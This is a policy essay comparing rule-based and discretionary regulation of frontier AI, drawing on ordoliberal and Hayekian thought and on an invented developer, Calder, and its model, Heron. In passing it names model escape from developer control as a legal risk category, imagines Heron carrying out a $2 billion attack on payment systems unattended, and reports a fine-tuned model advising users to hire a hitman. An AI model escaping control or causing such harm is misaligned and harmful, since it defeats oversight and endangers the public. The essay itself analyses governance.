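# General rules or case-by-case direction: two philosophies for overseeing advanced AI

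## Two ways to oversee AI developers, and how to tell them apart

Governments that worry about the dangers of advanced AI have to decide how closely to direct the companies that build it. They can set general rules for the whole industry, such as liability for damage or a duty to publish test results, and leave each company to run its business within them. Or they can let a public authority decide particular questions, such as whether a given model may go on sale. The choice is older than AI, and many of the arguments on each side come from economists and lawyers who were thinking about cartels, central planning and dangerous products.

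The companies at issue build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A single model can write, program, analyse images and do much else. Training one takes so much computing power that few companies can do it. *AI Chip Users* (2026), the research group Epoch AI's running estimate of who uses the world's AI chips, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026. The leading Chinese laboratories have less computing capacity but compete on capability.

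The laws that single out these models cover a short list of very large harms. California's frontier AI act, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in one incident. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they meet the EU's AI Act, has a similar list and adds the large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.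 The independent experts who chaired its drafting assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

### The two philosophies and four questions

Framework-setting means overseeing an activity through general rules that are announced in advance and leave particular results to the people and companies they govern. A general rule applies to everyone who fits its description and does not name any particular person or company. Outcome-steering means an authority decides particular results case by case. The German economist Walter Eucken made much the same distinction for economic policy as a whole.

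Few actual laws fit either definition completely. Four questions help to place a measure between them:

1. Does it apply to a class, or to a named company or model?
2. Is its content fixed before the facts, or decided after them?
3. How much discretion does the official have?
4. Does it fix the conditions under which companies work, or the result?

A rule requiring every frontier developer to report serious incidents within 15 days is framework-setting on all four counts. An order requiring one company to withdraw one model from the market is outcome-steering on all four. Most other measures are framework-setting on some counts and outcome-steering on others.

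American administrative law also distinguishes between rules for a class and decisions about named parties. ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies how agencies work, separates rulemaking, which is general and looks to the future, from adjudication, which settles the rights and liabilities of particular parties and ends in an order. Licensing counts as adjudication. But the statute's definition of a rule, in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, includes statements of "general or particular applicability", so an agency that sets future prices for a single company may be making a "rule". The legal label therefore does little to show whether a measure is aimed at a class or at one company. General wording can be just as uninformative, because there are so few frontier developers that a legislature could easily write a threshold only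 one of them has crossed.

The question about timing rests on the distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, is spelled out before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court or an official judges what a driver did. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more to follow and enforce, since people have to work out what the law will require of them and a judge later has to do the same. A rule is therefore worth the extra cost when many people face the same situation many times. Few companies develop frontier AI, and each new model may do things its predecessors could not, which is one reason to expect standards to play a larger part here than in road traffic.

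*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for frontier AI, using "principle" where lawyers often say "standard". For example, "AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a specified protocol is a rule. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues treat the difference as one of degree, and recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and making the requirements more specific as knowledge of the risks improves.

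When the law's content is decided is a separate question from when the law takes effect on a company. Control is ex ante if it comes before the harm, as a duty or an approval, and ex post if it comes after, as compensation or a penalty. Schuett and colleagues list licences, compulsory insurance and safety cases (a company's documented arguments that its system is safe enough) as ex ante measures, and liability, fines and removal from the market as ex post measures. Each philosophy includes measures of both kinds. Compulsory insurance and licences both come before the harm, but the insurance duty binds a whole class of companies while a licence concerns one applicant. Liability is a general rule that applies after the harm. An order removing a model from the market usually comes after the harm too, but it concerns only that model.

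Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between decisions that the law allows in a particular case. A clerk who checks whether a report arrived within 15 days has almost no discretion, while an official who judges whether a model's risks are acceptable has a lot. Two conscientious officials making that judgment could decide the same case differently.

### One model under both systems

Suppose a company called Calder trains a model called Heron. Late in training, Calder's testers find that Heron can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and carry out an entire attack without human help. The company and the model are invented, but the steps that follow come from a real law and a real proposal.

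Under framework-setting, roughly as California practises it, Calder can work out for itself before training starts whether the law applies, and no official has to designate Calder or Heron. According to the text in AGORA, a frontier model is one whose training takes more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), including any later fine-tuning. This is a compute threshold, an amount of calculation above which legal duties apply. Heavier duties fall on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. If Calder is that large, it must already have published a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it reviews them before release. The act requires the document and prescribes its topics, but Calder chooses the thresholds in it.

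When the testers report, Calder's management has nearly all the information and decides what to do with Heron without needing anyone's permission. The managers can shelve Heron, offer it to a few vetted customers or release it widely with safeguards, as long as they comply with Calder's own framework. If Calder uses Heron internally, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use, by default every three months. By the time it releases Heron, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

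Suppose Calder releases Heron, and Heron, running unattended for a customer, breaks into payment systems and causes $2 billion in property damage. Calder must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It faces civil penalties if it broke its own framework or misled the public about the risk. Where liability law is strong, the victims can also sue. A court then decides who pays, using evidence that did not exist when Calder's managers decided to release Heron.

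If a human criminal had directed the same attack with Heron's help, it would apparently fall outside the California act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The EU code, by contrast, includes models that make large attacks easier for malicious people. California's definition is public, so Calder can read it in advance. But it is arguably too narrow for a model like Heron, and no official can change it for this case. This is a familiar weakness of rules, which can wrongly include or exclude some conduct.

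Under outcome-steering, an official decides whether a system can be released. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) describes how this might work for the riskiest systems, modelled on the regulation of aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Calder tests Heron, as before, but then has to submit a safety case and wait for a decision. The regulator examines the evidence with help from independent experts and decides what level of risk is acceptable. It might refuse release or allow it with safeguards. It might also order Calder to give Heron first to the people who maintain the vulnerable software, so that they can fix the flaws before attackers get the tool. After release, Calder and the regulator keep evaluating the harm and adjust the safeguards as they learn more.

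Calder bears the burden of proof throughout. Anderljung and Korinek defend this on the grounds that the risks are high and that industry has far more technical expertise than the regulator. That gap is also a problem for their proposal, because the official depends on Calder for much of the evidence. But the official can compare Calder's safety case with those of its competitors and can give weight to losses that would fall on strangers. Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations partly on the assumptions that developers' incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Both assumptions seem right, but people who worry more about incentives than about information will be more willing to let the official decide on Heron.

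Either way, the decision's effect may not last long. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, 6 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking ability as of October 2026. If that gap persists, refusing Heron would delay public access to such a tool by months, unless the authority also has power over the developers of open models.

### Where the distinction is easy to misread

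Framework-setting can be strict. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch", which is fair, but the act is light because it demands little, not because its rules are general. A law that forbade everyone to train models above a stated capability would also be a general rule. The central prohibition in the bill to ban superintelligent AI, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, is such a rule. Outcome-steering can also be mild. An authority that approved almost every model within a week would burden companies less than a harsh liability rule.

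Performance standards can also be misread as outcome-steering because they name a result, but they require the same result of everyone. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, by Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, contrasts an emission limit for all new cars with a requirement that all new cars carry a specific type of catalytic converter. Only the emission limit lets manufacturers choose the means, but both rules bind every manufacturer alike. An AI equivalent might bar any model on the market from completing more than a stated share of a standard set of hacking tasks. Heron would pass or fail like any other model. A measure becomes outcome-steering when an authority picks the result for a particular company or model, so we need to ask both whether a measure sets conditions or results and whether it applies to a class or a named target. If officials choose the hacking tasks after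 seeing what Heron can do, they regain discretion over its result.

General duties are the hardest to classify. A duty of care legally requires reasonable steps to prevent harm without listing those steps. It binds everyone, so it looks like a framework, but somebody has to decide what it requires of Heron. Under the EU code, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, decide whether to proceed, and send a report to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, before the model goes on the market. Under the code's objectives, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Calder could therefore keep every commitment and an official could still consider Heron's safeguards inadequate. If Calder can find out what the duty means only by asking that official about Heron,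 the duty works much like a licence. Published guidance, consistency with earlier decisions and review by courts all make it more like a general rule.

Licensing systems contain general rules too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that, under US law, the criteria for certifying AI models would probably be rules of general applicability, which an agency ordinarily has to publish for comment before it adopts them. The more settled those criteria are, the less room the official who handles Heron's application has to steer. Agencies also have some freedom to choose between general rules and ad hoc decisions. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this choice lies primarily with the agency. It upheld an order by the federal securities regulator about share dealing by a company's managers, although the regulator had never adopted a general rule on the point.

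Real systems mix the two philosophies, so it is more useful to ask who makes each decision than which philosophy a country follows. For Heron, the questions are who sets the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, who runs the tests, who decides on release and who can reverse that decision. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) similarly separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. They argue that different parties hold these powers and that no structure connects them. In their assessment, an outsider can ask, warn or publish at most laboratories, but cannot stop anything.

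## The ordoliberal case for general rules

Much of the case for framework-setting comes from ordoliberalism, a German school of thought which holds that a strong state should set and enforce the rules of a competitive economy but not direct it. The economist Walter Eucken and the lawyers Franz Böhm and Hans Großmann-Doerth founded the school at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s. They were thinking about industries such as coal, steel and chemicals, where a few companies had become powerful enough to make the state serve their interests. Frontier AI also has very few companies, so much of the argument applies to it, though some of its steps fit AI badly.

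### Cartels, then central direction

A cartel is an agreement between competitors to hold up prices or divide a market. Küsters and Oakes (2021) report in *Taming Giants* that Germany had 4 cartel agreements in 1865, about 600 on the eve of the First World War and 2,100 in 1930. The country's highest court supported them, and many economists thought that free competition led to giant enterprises. Böhm knew the system from inside, having worked in the cartel department of the Ministry of Economics from 1926 (Joerges 2022, *Authoritarian Liberalism, authoritarian managerialism and the search for alternatives*).

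The Nazi government then made cartels a tool of state direction, forcing companies into 1,600 new agreements between 1933 and 1936. Direction also spread from one field to the next. Eucken described this in a 1947 talk, which Kolev and Horn (2022) translate in *Walter Eucken on Competitive Order at the Founding Meeting*. The government began to allocate foreign currency centrally in 1934, and as a result had to manage labour centrally too, which nobody had foreseen. Eucken thought the laws against cartels that the occupying powers introduced after the war would change nothing, because central offices still allocated iron, coal and leather, and the executives who had run the cartels now ran the state monopolies.

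Eucken concluded that central direction had failed, as had the laissez-faire policy of the nineteenth century before it. In *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation*, a 1949 essay, Eucken (2006) argues that the state was never absent under laissez-faire, since governments wrote strict laws on property, contracts, companies and patents. Their mistake, he argues, was to let private groups fight over the rules of the game as well as over prices, which allowed powerful groups to shape the rules to suit themselves.

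### Framework and process

Eucken therefore distinguished two kinds of economic policy. *Ordnungspolitik* sets the framework in which people and companies make their own decisions, for example by banning price-fixing. *Prozesspolitik* intervenes in the economic process to bring about a particular result, for example by setting the price of coal. Vanberg (2004), in *The Freiburg School*, reports that the founders compared the rule-maker to a gardener, who creates the conditions for growth and holds back weeds, rather than to an engineer, who builds the thing itself.

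These are roughly framework-setting and outcome-steering, but Eucken's idea of a framework includes the structure of each market as well as the law, because the same statute can produce ten competitors or one monopolist. A government that has passed good rules therefore still has to monitor the market structures that develop under them.

Eucken set out his principles most fully in a book that appeared in 1952, two years after his death. The constituent principles create a competitive order. Wörsdörfer (2023), in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*, counts eight of them:

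- Competition: every economic measure should help to establish or keep a working price system under competition.
- Stable money: prices can guide decisions only if money holds its value, and Eucken preferred a fixed monetary rule to a central bank's judgment.
- Open markets: neither governments nor companies may shut out newcomers, whether by import bans, licences or exclusive contracts.
- Private property: owners look for the best use of what they own, provided that competition keeps their power in check.
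- Freedom of contract: people may make their own bargains, but not bargains that destroy other people's freedom to do so.
- Liability: whoever makes a decision and stands to gain from it also bears the losses.
- Constancy: economic policy should be stable and predictable enough for companies to plan long investments.
- Interdependence: the principles support each other, so a government cannot pick a few and expect them to work.

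Eucken accepted that a competitive order would still have defects. Four regulating principles deal with these:

- Market power: a public office dissolves avoidable monopolies and supervises the rest.
- Incomes: the state redistributes some income, because competition alone can leave people too poor.
- External effects: the state corrects damage that companies do to others without paying for it, such as pollution.
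- Abnormal supply reactions: the state may act where a falling price increases supply, as when workers put in longer hours because wages have dropped.

### How steering breeds privilege

Eucken's argument against steering starts from the premise that sellers would rather not compete. He asks why three bakers in a thirteenth-century town should undercut each other when they could agree on a price. He thought the same temptation existed in every industry. If courts enforce whatever contracts people sign, some people will sign cartel agreements.

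Companies that have gained power in this way then ask the state to protect it with a tariff, an exclusive licence or a ban on new factories. Each of these is a privilege, an advantage that the law gives to some and withholds from others in the same position. Case-by-case policy makes privileges easy to grant, because an official takes one request at a time and has discretion over the answer. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (Wörsdörfer, 2023) lists the school's objections to such policy: companies cannot predict the decisions, officials often make them in private, and the discretion attracts unelected lobbyists who represent a fraction of society.

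Lobbying then makes companies and the government depend on each other. Eucken, quoted by Vanberg, wrote that the state first encourages private economic power and "then becomes partially dependent on it". The Freiburg School called this refeudalisation. Economists now call it rent-seeking, the pursuit of income through political favours instead of production. The school concluded that the state must be strong enough to set rules that powerful companies dislike, but that the law must bar it from deciding particular outcomes, because the power to do so makes the state worth capturing.

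Calder is the invented developer whose model, Heron, can carry out cyberattacks unaided. Suppose a regulator clears Heron in June but holds back a competitor's similar model until December. Even if the regulator considered only safety, Calder has had six months without a rival. Every developer now has a reason to hire the regulator's former staff and to argue at length that its own model is different. Developers would gain less from either tactic under a single published test that each model either passes or fails.

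Companies could still gain by lobbying over the wording of the test. An ordoliberal can answer that the wording is public, that the legislature settles it once, and that a company cannot easily write itself an advantage without giving the same advantage to everyone else. This answer works well for a rule that covers thousands of bakers, but less well for one that covers perhaps 15 companies, each of which can calculate how a given threshold would affect it and its rivals. The privilege argument is therefore weaker for frontier AI than for most industries, although having so few companies also makes a discretionary regulator easier to lobby.

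### Private power and liability

The ordoliberals wanted general rules to restrain companies. At a 1949 meeting of the Mont Pèlerin Society, an international association of liberal scholars, Eucken clashed over monopoly, and what the law should do about it, with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who wanted an "unhampered" market. Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, later defended cartels as voluntary contracts like any others. Eucken and Böhm saw a cartel as an attempt by companies to escape the rules they were supposed to compete under. Böhm valued competition above all because it takes power away from people, and called it "the most magnificent and most ingenious instrument of deprivation of power in history".

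The founders also distrusted rules that companies write for themselves. In his 1933 inaugural lecture, Großmann-Doerth attacked what he called the self-created law of the business community, meaning standard terms of sale that replaced ordinary contract law. The safety frameworks that California requires, in which large AI developers choose their own thresholds, look like a modern example.

Liability also checks private power, which helps explain why it is one of the constituent principles. If companies keep the profits from a risky decision and strangers bear the losses, competition rewards whoever takes the most risk at other people's expense. The principle also counts against regulators. An official who wrongly refuses Heron costs Calder's shareholders money, and one who wrongly approves it harms the victims, but the official bears neither loss. Eucken was thinking of ordinary business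 losses, and he does not settle whether liability can restrain a developer when the damage may exceed everything it owns.

### Can any state resist the lobbies?

An obvious objection is that ordoliberalism requires a state that lobbies cannot capture, and no government has ever been one. If lobbies captured the Weimar Republic, it is unclear why they would not also capture whoever writes the rules of competition.

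Eucken wanted an independent monopoly office, subject only to the law and outside the economics ministry, where interested parties have more influence. He thought it as indispensable as a supreme court. He also expected the office to face fewer and weaker opponents, because open markets, reformed patents and a ban on exclusionary tactics would prevent most monopolies from forming.

This is somewhat circular, because a competitive economy needs a strong state to create it and a strong state needs a competitive economy to protect it from pressure. Eucken partly concedes this, writing that a modern state cannot effectively supervise monopolies that already dominate large parts of industry, because the interest groups are too strong. This matters for frontier AI, where few companies can afford to take part at all. Eucken's account implies that governments should set rules before such companies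 become indispensable to them.

Later writers tried to do without the assumption of a virtuous state. The American economist James Buchanan developed constitutional economics, which separates the choice of rules from the choices people make under them. People who do not know which side of a future dispute they will be on may agree on a general rule even if they could never agree on a particular outcome. A constitution can then forbid privileges, leaving lobbyists with none to seek. Vanberg reads the Freiburg School in the same way, and *Standing on the shoulders of giants or science?* (Feld and Köhler, 2023) also draws parallels between Buchanan's work and ordoliberalism. Constitutional limits are a better answer than hoping for incorruptible officials. But a government still has to enforce those limits on itself, and AI developers, unlike the people in Buchanan's argument, know quite well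 which side of a compute threshold they will be on.

Ordoliberalism had mixed success in Germany. Krieger and Nientiedt (2023), in *The Renaissance of Ordoliberalism in the 1970s and 1980s*, credit the school with a direct influence on post-war law. One of Eucken's students drafted the 1948 act that abolished price controls, and Böhm sat on the commission that prepared an early version of the 1957 antitrust law. But ordoliberals failed to secure their larger aim, a constitution that would bind economic policy. Joerges recounts that the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the theory in two judgments and that organised industry regained much of its old role in the 1950s. Ordoliberals then put their hopes in the European treaties, where undistorted competition later became one aim among several.

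The founders also seem to have overestimated the damage that steering would do. Rich democracies often intervene in particular markets, and most have kept their growth and their freedoms. Estimates of what rent-seeking costs them range from almost nothing to a quarter of national income, too wide a range to support a firm conclusion. The privilege argument is better read as a claim about recurring harm from discretion than as a prediction of collapse.

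### The charge of authoritarian liberalism

Other critics worry that the strong state itself would be dangerous. *Ordoliberalism and the Evolution of Norms* cites Haselbach and Ptak as accusing the school of authoritarian liberalism, roughly the use of a strong state to protect the market from democracy. A related charge is elitism, since experts appear to decide which rules are good for everyone else.

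The constitutional theorist Hermann Heller coined the phrase "authoritarian liberalism" in response to a 1932 speech to business leaders by Carl Schmitt, later the Nazis' leading jurist. Joerges notes that Heller was writing only about Schmitt and never mentioned the future ordoliberals. Joerges admits that he once thought otherwise himself. Schmitt wanted politics to dominate the economy, whereas the ordoliberals wanted rules that would constrain politics.

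Joerges does not acquit them, however. Böhm borrowed Schmitt's idea of a constitution as a "complete decision" and applied it to the economy, though possibly to turn it against Schmitt. Joerges writes that those who wrote the school's 1936 manifesto "were not democrats" and did not have a pluralist democracy in mind. They did oppose the Nazis. Eucken and Böhm belonged to the Confessing Church, the Protestant movement that resisted Nazi control, and some members of the school risked their lives.

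Whether the theory is undemocratic does not depend on its founders' politics. Its modern defenders argue that a proposed rule is only an input to democratic debate. Voters and parliaments still have to weigh, for example, how far patents should reward invention at the expense of competition, and Eucken's principles do not give a single correct answer. Defenders can add that steering is often less democratic, because a parliament debates a general rule in public while an official may settle a company's case in private. This seems right, though incomplete. A parliament that votes for a threshold on dangerous hacking ability has more say over Heron than one that leaves the matter to an agency.

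The objection still partly applies to rules that are hard to change. A constitutional limit on intervention constrains future majorities as well as lobbyists, and in a fast-moving field those majorities may know much more than the people who wrote the limit. Ordinary legislation avoids most of this problem, but lobbyists can influence it more easily.

### Eucken's monopoly office

Eucken may not have kept to his own distinction. He wanted the monopoly office to make unavoidable monopolies, such as a city's gas supplier, behave as if they faced competition. His example is a chemical plant that is the only maker of a medicine. The office would set a price that balances supply and demand and just covers the cost of the last unit produced. It would revise that price from time to time, and could set it low enough to cause losses if the company had neglected possible improvements. He warned that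 the management's cost figures would be imprecise and would need strict checking.

The office is steering outcomes, because it picks a named company, examines its circumstances and uses considerable judgment to set the result. Vanberg concedes in part that "complete competition", the standard the office was supposed to imitate, describes an outcome and fits poorly with a theory about procedures.

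Ordoliberals reply that the regulating principles apply only under conditions that the law defines beforehand, and that the office has a single guideline to follow. The office also acts only where the constituent principles have failed to prevent a monopoly, which Eucken expected to be rare. To keep such cases few, he proposed requiring patent owners to license their inventions to all serious applicants for a reasonable fee. The patent office would set the terms only if the parties could not agree.

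The guideline proved difficult to use. German law adopted a rule against the abuse of market power, but Friedrich Hayek and others objected that nobody can know what price competition would have produced. According to Krieger and Nientiedt, ordoliberals moved in the 1970s towards preventing dominant positions from arising, which requires less judgment from officials.

For AI, the principle on external effects matters more than the one on monopoly. A model that helps someone attack a payment system harms people who never dealt with its developer, so even Eucken would consider correcting the problem a proper task for the state. He could accept an intervention against a single model if the law specified the trigger in advance. But a trigger such as "unacceptable risk" may leave an official as much discretion as the imaginary competitive price did. A trigger based on the result of a fixed test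 would leave much less, if anyone can devise a test that tracks the danger.

### What ordoliberals have said about AI

Manuel Wörsdörfer, a scholar of business and computing ethics, has applied a revised version of ordoliberalism to the EU's AI Act. He assessed the 2023 draft, which the European Parliament had approved but not yet negotiated with the member states, so his criticisms may not all apply to the current law. He welcomed that the draft was legally binding, applied beyond the EU's borders and created a public database of high-risk systems. Its division of work between the EU and its member states also fitted the ordoliberal preference for decentralised government. But he found seven weaknesses and proposed a reform for each.

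| Weakness in the 2023 draft | Proposed reform |
|---|---|
| Providers assess their own high-risk systems before sale | Compulsory audits by independent third parties |
| Private standards bodies, where industry has most influence, write technical rules | A role for consumers, workers and civil society, with democratic and judicial oversight |
| People whom AI systems harm have no right under the act to complain or sue | Individual and collective complaints, access to information and liability for harm |
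| Workers have little protection against AI monitoring and management | More workplace systems in the high-risk or banned categories, and a right to object |
| Seven kinds of oversight body have unclear relations | A clear division of tasks and a more independent European board |
| The Commission expected between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff per member state | More money and more specialists for regulators |
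| Energy use, water use and electronic waste receive little attention | Binding environmental requirements |

All these reforms would add regulation. The first two follow directly from the privilege argument. The bodies that certify AI systems charge the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient, and large developers have the money and expertise to dominate the committees that write standards. Wörsdörfer points out that discretion remains even when officials have none, because under self-assessment the provider decides whether its system counts as high-risk and whether it has met the requirements.

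Liability and environmental costs also come directly from Eucken's lists. The other demands are less closely tied to his work. Eucken saw trade unions as a counterweight to employers, but many of the detailed demands come from legal scholars and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and one could support them without knowing ordoliberal theory. It is hard to tell how much the theory adds, since other critics had already drawn up most of the list.

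Other authors who draw on the school also want firmer rules. Wörsdörfer's article on AI ethics criticizes the debate for relying too much on voluntary codes and calls for binding law combined with competition policy. Küsters and Oakes want competition authorities to use outright prohibitions and structural remedies against large technology companies. *In Search of Laws of Robotics*, a paper from the German think tank Centre for European Policy (cep), starts from guidelines that OpenAI had proposed and explores how to combine ordoliberal constitutional principles with AI ethics. Hälterlein's *Imagining and Governing Artificial Intelligence* treats Germany's national strategy, "AI Made in Germany", as an ordoliberal way of governing the technology.

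Wörsdörfer's demand for audits exposes a conflict between the school's principles. A duty to undergo an independent audit is a general rule and reduces companies' power to judge themselves. But Eucken held that some licensing systems close markets, and OpenAI or Google could afford an expensive audit before every launch more easily than a new entrant could. Wörsdörfer says little about this cost. An ordoliberal committed to open markets would want published audit criteria, several competing auditors who do not depend on the largest developers for their income, and fees that a small company can pay.

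## Hayek's arguments from dispersed knowledge and the rule of law

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist of Eucken's generation, also preferred general rules to official direction, but mostly for other reasons. He argued that no authority can gather the facts it would need to direct an economy, and that people are free only when state coercion follows general rules announced in advance. Ealy (2010), in *The Evolution of Rule of Law in Hayek's Thought, 1935-1955*, traces the argument about freedom to Hayek's earlier work on central planning, so the two arguments have a common origin. They are still logically separate, because an official could know everything and still play favourites, or be perfectly fair but lack the facts.

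### The knowledge problem

Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody ever has all the information needed to find the best use of a society's resources. It exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people. If one mind knew every resource, technique and preference, finding the best use would be a matter of logic. Economists can state the condition that use would have to meet, which is that the rate at which one good can replace another must be the same in every use.

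Hayek concedes that a panel of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge. His argument concerns another kind, which he calls knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. Statistics cannot convey such facts to a central board, because they lump together items that differ in place or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. The facts also change daily. Hayek concludes that the board has to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

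That person still needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of companies use less tin or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce, and they do not need to.

### Do regulators know enough about AI?

Jeffrey Depp, a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, applies this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, an essay published by the International Center for Law & Economics in 2026. American politicians argue about whether Washington or the states should regulate AI. Depp thinks they should first ask whether either can do it effectively, and believes neither can, because neither knows enough to determine what AI should become. Depp regards this ignorance as permanent. Few experts foresaw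 how people would use the internet or smartphones, and better forecasts will not remove the uncertainty. Depp wants policies that leave companies free to experiment and learn from failure, but not a regulatory vacuum. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) argues similarly that AI's global production chain has too many interdependent parts for central regulation to work.

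The argument is strong where it concerns the benefits of AI. Suppose an official has to decide whether Calder may release Heron. Thousands of hospitals, banks and software companies might use Heron to find their own flaws first. Each knows roughly what that would be worth to it. The official does not, and will never hear from most of them, so much of the loss from a refusal will be invisible.

The argument from dispersed knowledge is weaker when applied to the dangers of AI. Whether Heron can break into a well-defended network is a technical question of the kind Hayek was willing to leave to experts, and an official can answer it without any view on what AI should become. The complexity of the production chain is a good reason not to plan chip output, but it has little bearing on whether a finished model is safe to sell.

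Prices do not reflect this danger either. The price of tin reflects its scarcity because people who want tin have to pay for it, but the people whose savings Heron might wipe out neither buy nor sell Heron. Calder's price depends on its computing costs and on what customers will pay, so it could be the same whether the chance of a $2 billion attack was one in ten or one in a million. A liability rule could add some of that expected damage to the price, but the missing information would then come from a law. Kolt (2024) similarly doubts that market forces will deal with rare, catastrophic "black swan" harms from AI.

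The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* points out that markets also work through reputation and other feedback. This probably explains why developers correct many ordinary faults without a regulator. A model that gives bad tax advice, for example, loses customers. But feedback from a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. Depp's case for experiment has the same limit, since people can learn from failures only if they can recover from them.

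### Knowledge that a few companies hold

Hayek's argument also depends on the relevant knowledge being dispersed. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, observes that private companies hold most of the important knowledge about frontier models and protect it through trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. Engineers can buy a car and crash it, or take a medical device apart, but university researchers cannot rebuild a frontier model, because training one costs at least tens of millions of dollars. They also cannot study how millions of people use it, because the company holds the data.

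A government can question five companies much more easily than every shipper and estate agent in a country. In 2023, Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national registry to collect information from AI developers. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so enforcement would not depend on officials alone. The government could also suspend a registration, which would quickly take a model off the market and would let officials use a general duty to disclose to steer developers.

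A regulator can question Calder but may struggle to get honest answers. In Hayek's market, people act on what they know because they profit from it, whereas Calder may profit from keeping quiet about Heron. But this is the ordinary problem of a regulated company that knows more than its regulator, and governments have tools for it, including inspections, penalties for false statements and their own tests. The British government's testing of models suggests that officials can learn a good deal.

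State testing has some support in Hayek's work. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he counts as proper government services those that help people acquire "reliable knowledge about facts of general significance", such as standard weights and measures, land surveys and statistics. A public test of hacking ability seems to belong on this list, as long as the government does not claim a monopoly on testing.

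A harder problem is that some of the knowledge does not exist yet. Howell (2024) argues in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* that developers themselves are still learning what their systems can do. Howell borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Hadfield describes a result that nobody had predicted and nobody can fully explain. Researchers trained a publicly available model on insecure computer code, and it began advising users to hire a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse.

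This weakens both the case for the regulator and the case for the man on the spot. Calder's managers know more about Heron than any official does, but they may have little idea what it will do when a million customers use it. When both are guessing, it matters more who a wrong guess would harm, and Calder's managers would bear only part of that harm.

### Ignorance among those who write the rules

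People who write frameworks have a knowledge problem too. *Ignorance and the Incentive Structure confronting Policymakers* treats policymakers' ignorance as a general problem, whether or not experts run the state. AI law offers several examples. Howell counts 767 uses of "risk" in the EU's AI Act, which mentions uncertainty only in the legal sense, and concludes that its drafters assumed companies already know the dangers. According to Hadfield, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report the results of safety tests but did not specify which tests to run. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that many compute thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models. Much of those models' ability came from further training after the main run, which the people who chose the thresholds had not anticipated.

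Hayek argues that a general rule requires less knowledge than a plan, because the lawmaker tries only to make the rule beneficial in most cases and leaves people to fit it to their own circumstances. A farmer and a banker can both use property law, for example, without legislators having to know either business.

For catastrophic risk the answer is less convincing. A rule that works in 99 cases out of 100 is excellent for contracts, but poor if the hundredth case is an attack on the payment system. The drafters especially need to be right about rare events, which they know least about. An official who decides case by case can at least look at Heron before deciding. Hayek's argument from dispersed knowledge therefore gives good reasons to keep officials from choosing what AI is for, but weaker ones to keep them from judging whether a particular model is dangerous.

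### Acemoglu's reading of Hayek

The economist Daron Acemoglu goes further and uses Hayek's essay as an argument for regulation. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, he reads it as a case for decentralisation in general, of which the market is one form. He rejects the idea that AI undermines this case by making central planning feasible, partly because Hayek cared about creating new information as well as processing what exists, and partly because planners may use good information badly. Stalin, for example, had enough information about Ukraine's grain in the early 1930s, and used it to extract as much grain as possible while about five million people starved.

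Acemoglu is more worried that markets may stop being decentralised. Google and Microsoft were leading AI development and were, in his view, in the business of centralising information. A large share of humanity might end up getting its information from one model. If markets were valuable because they were decentralised, Hayek's followers should consider regulation that restores decentralisation.

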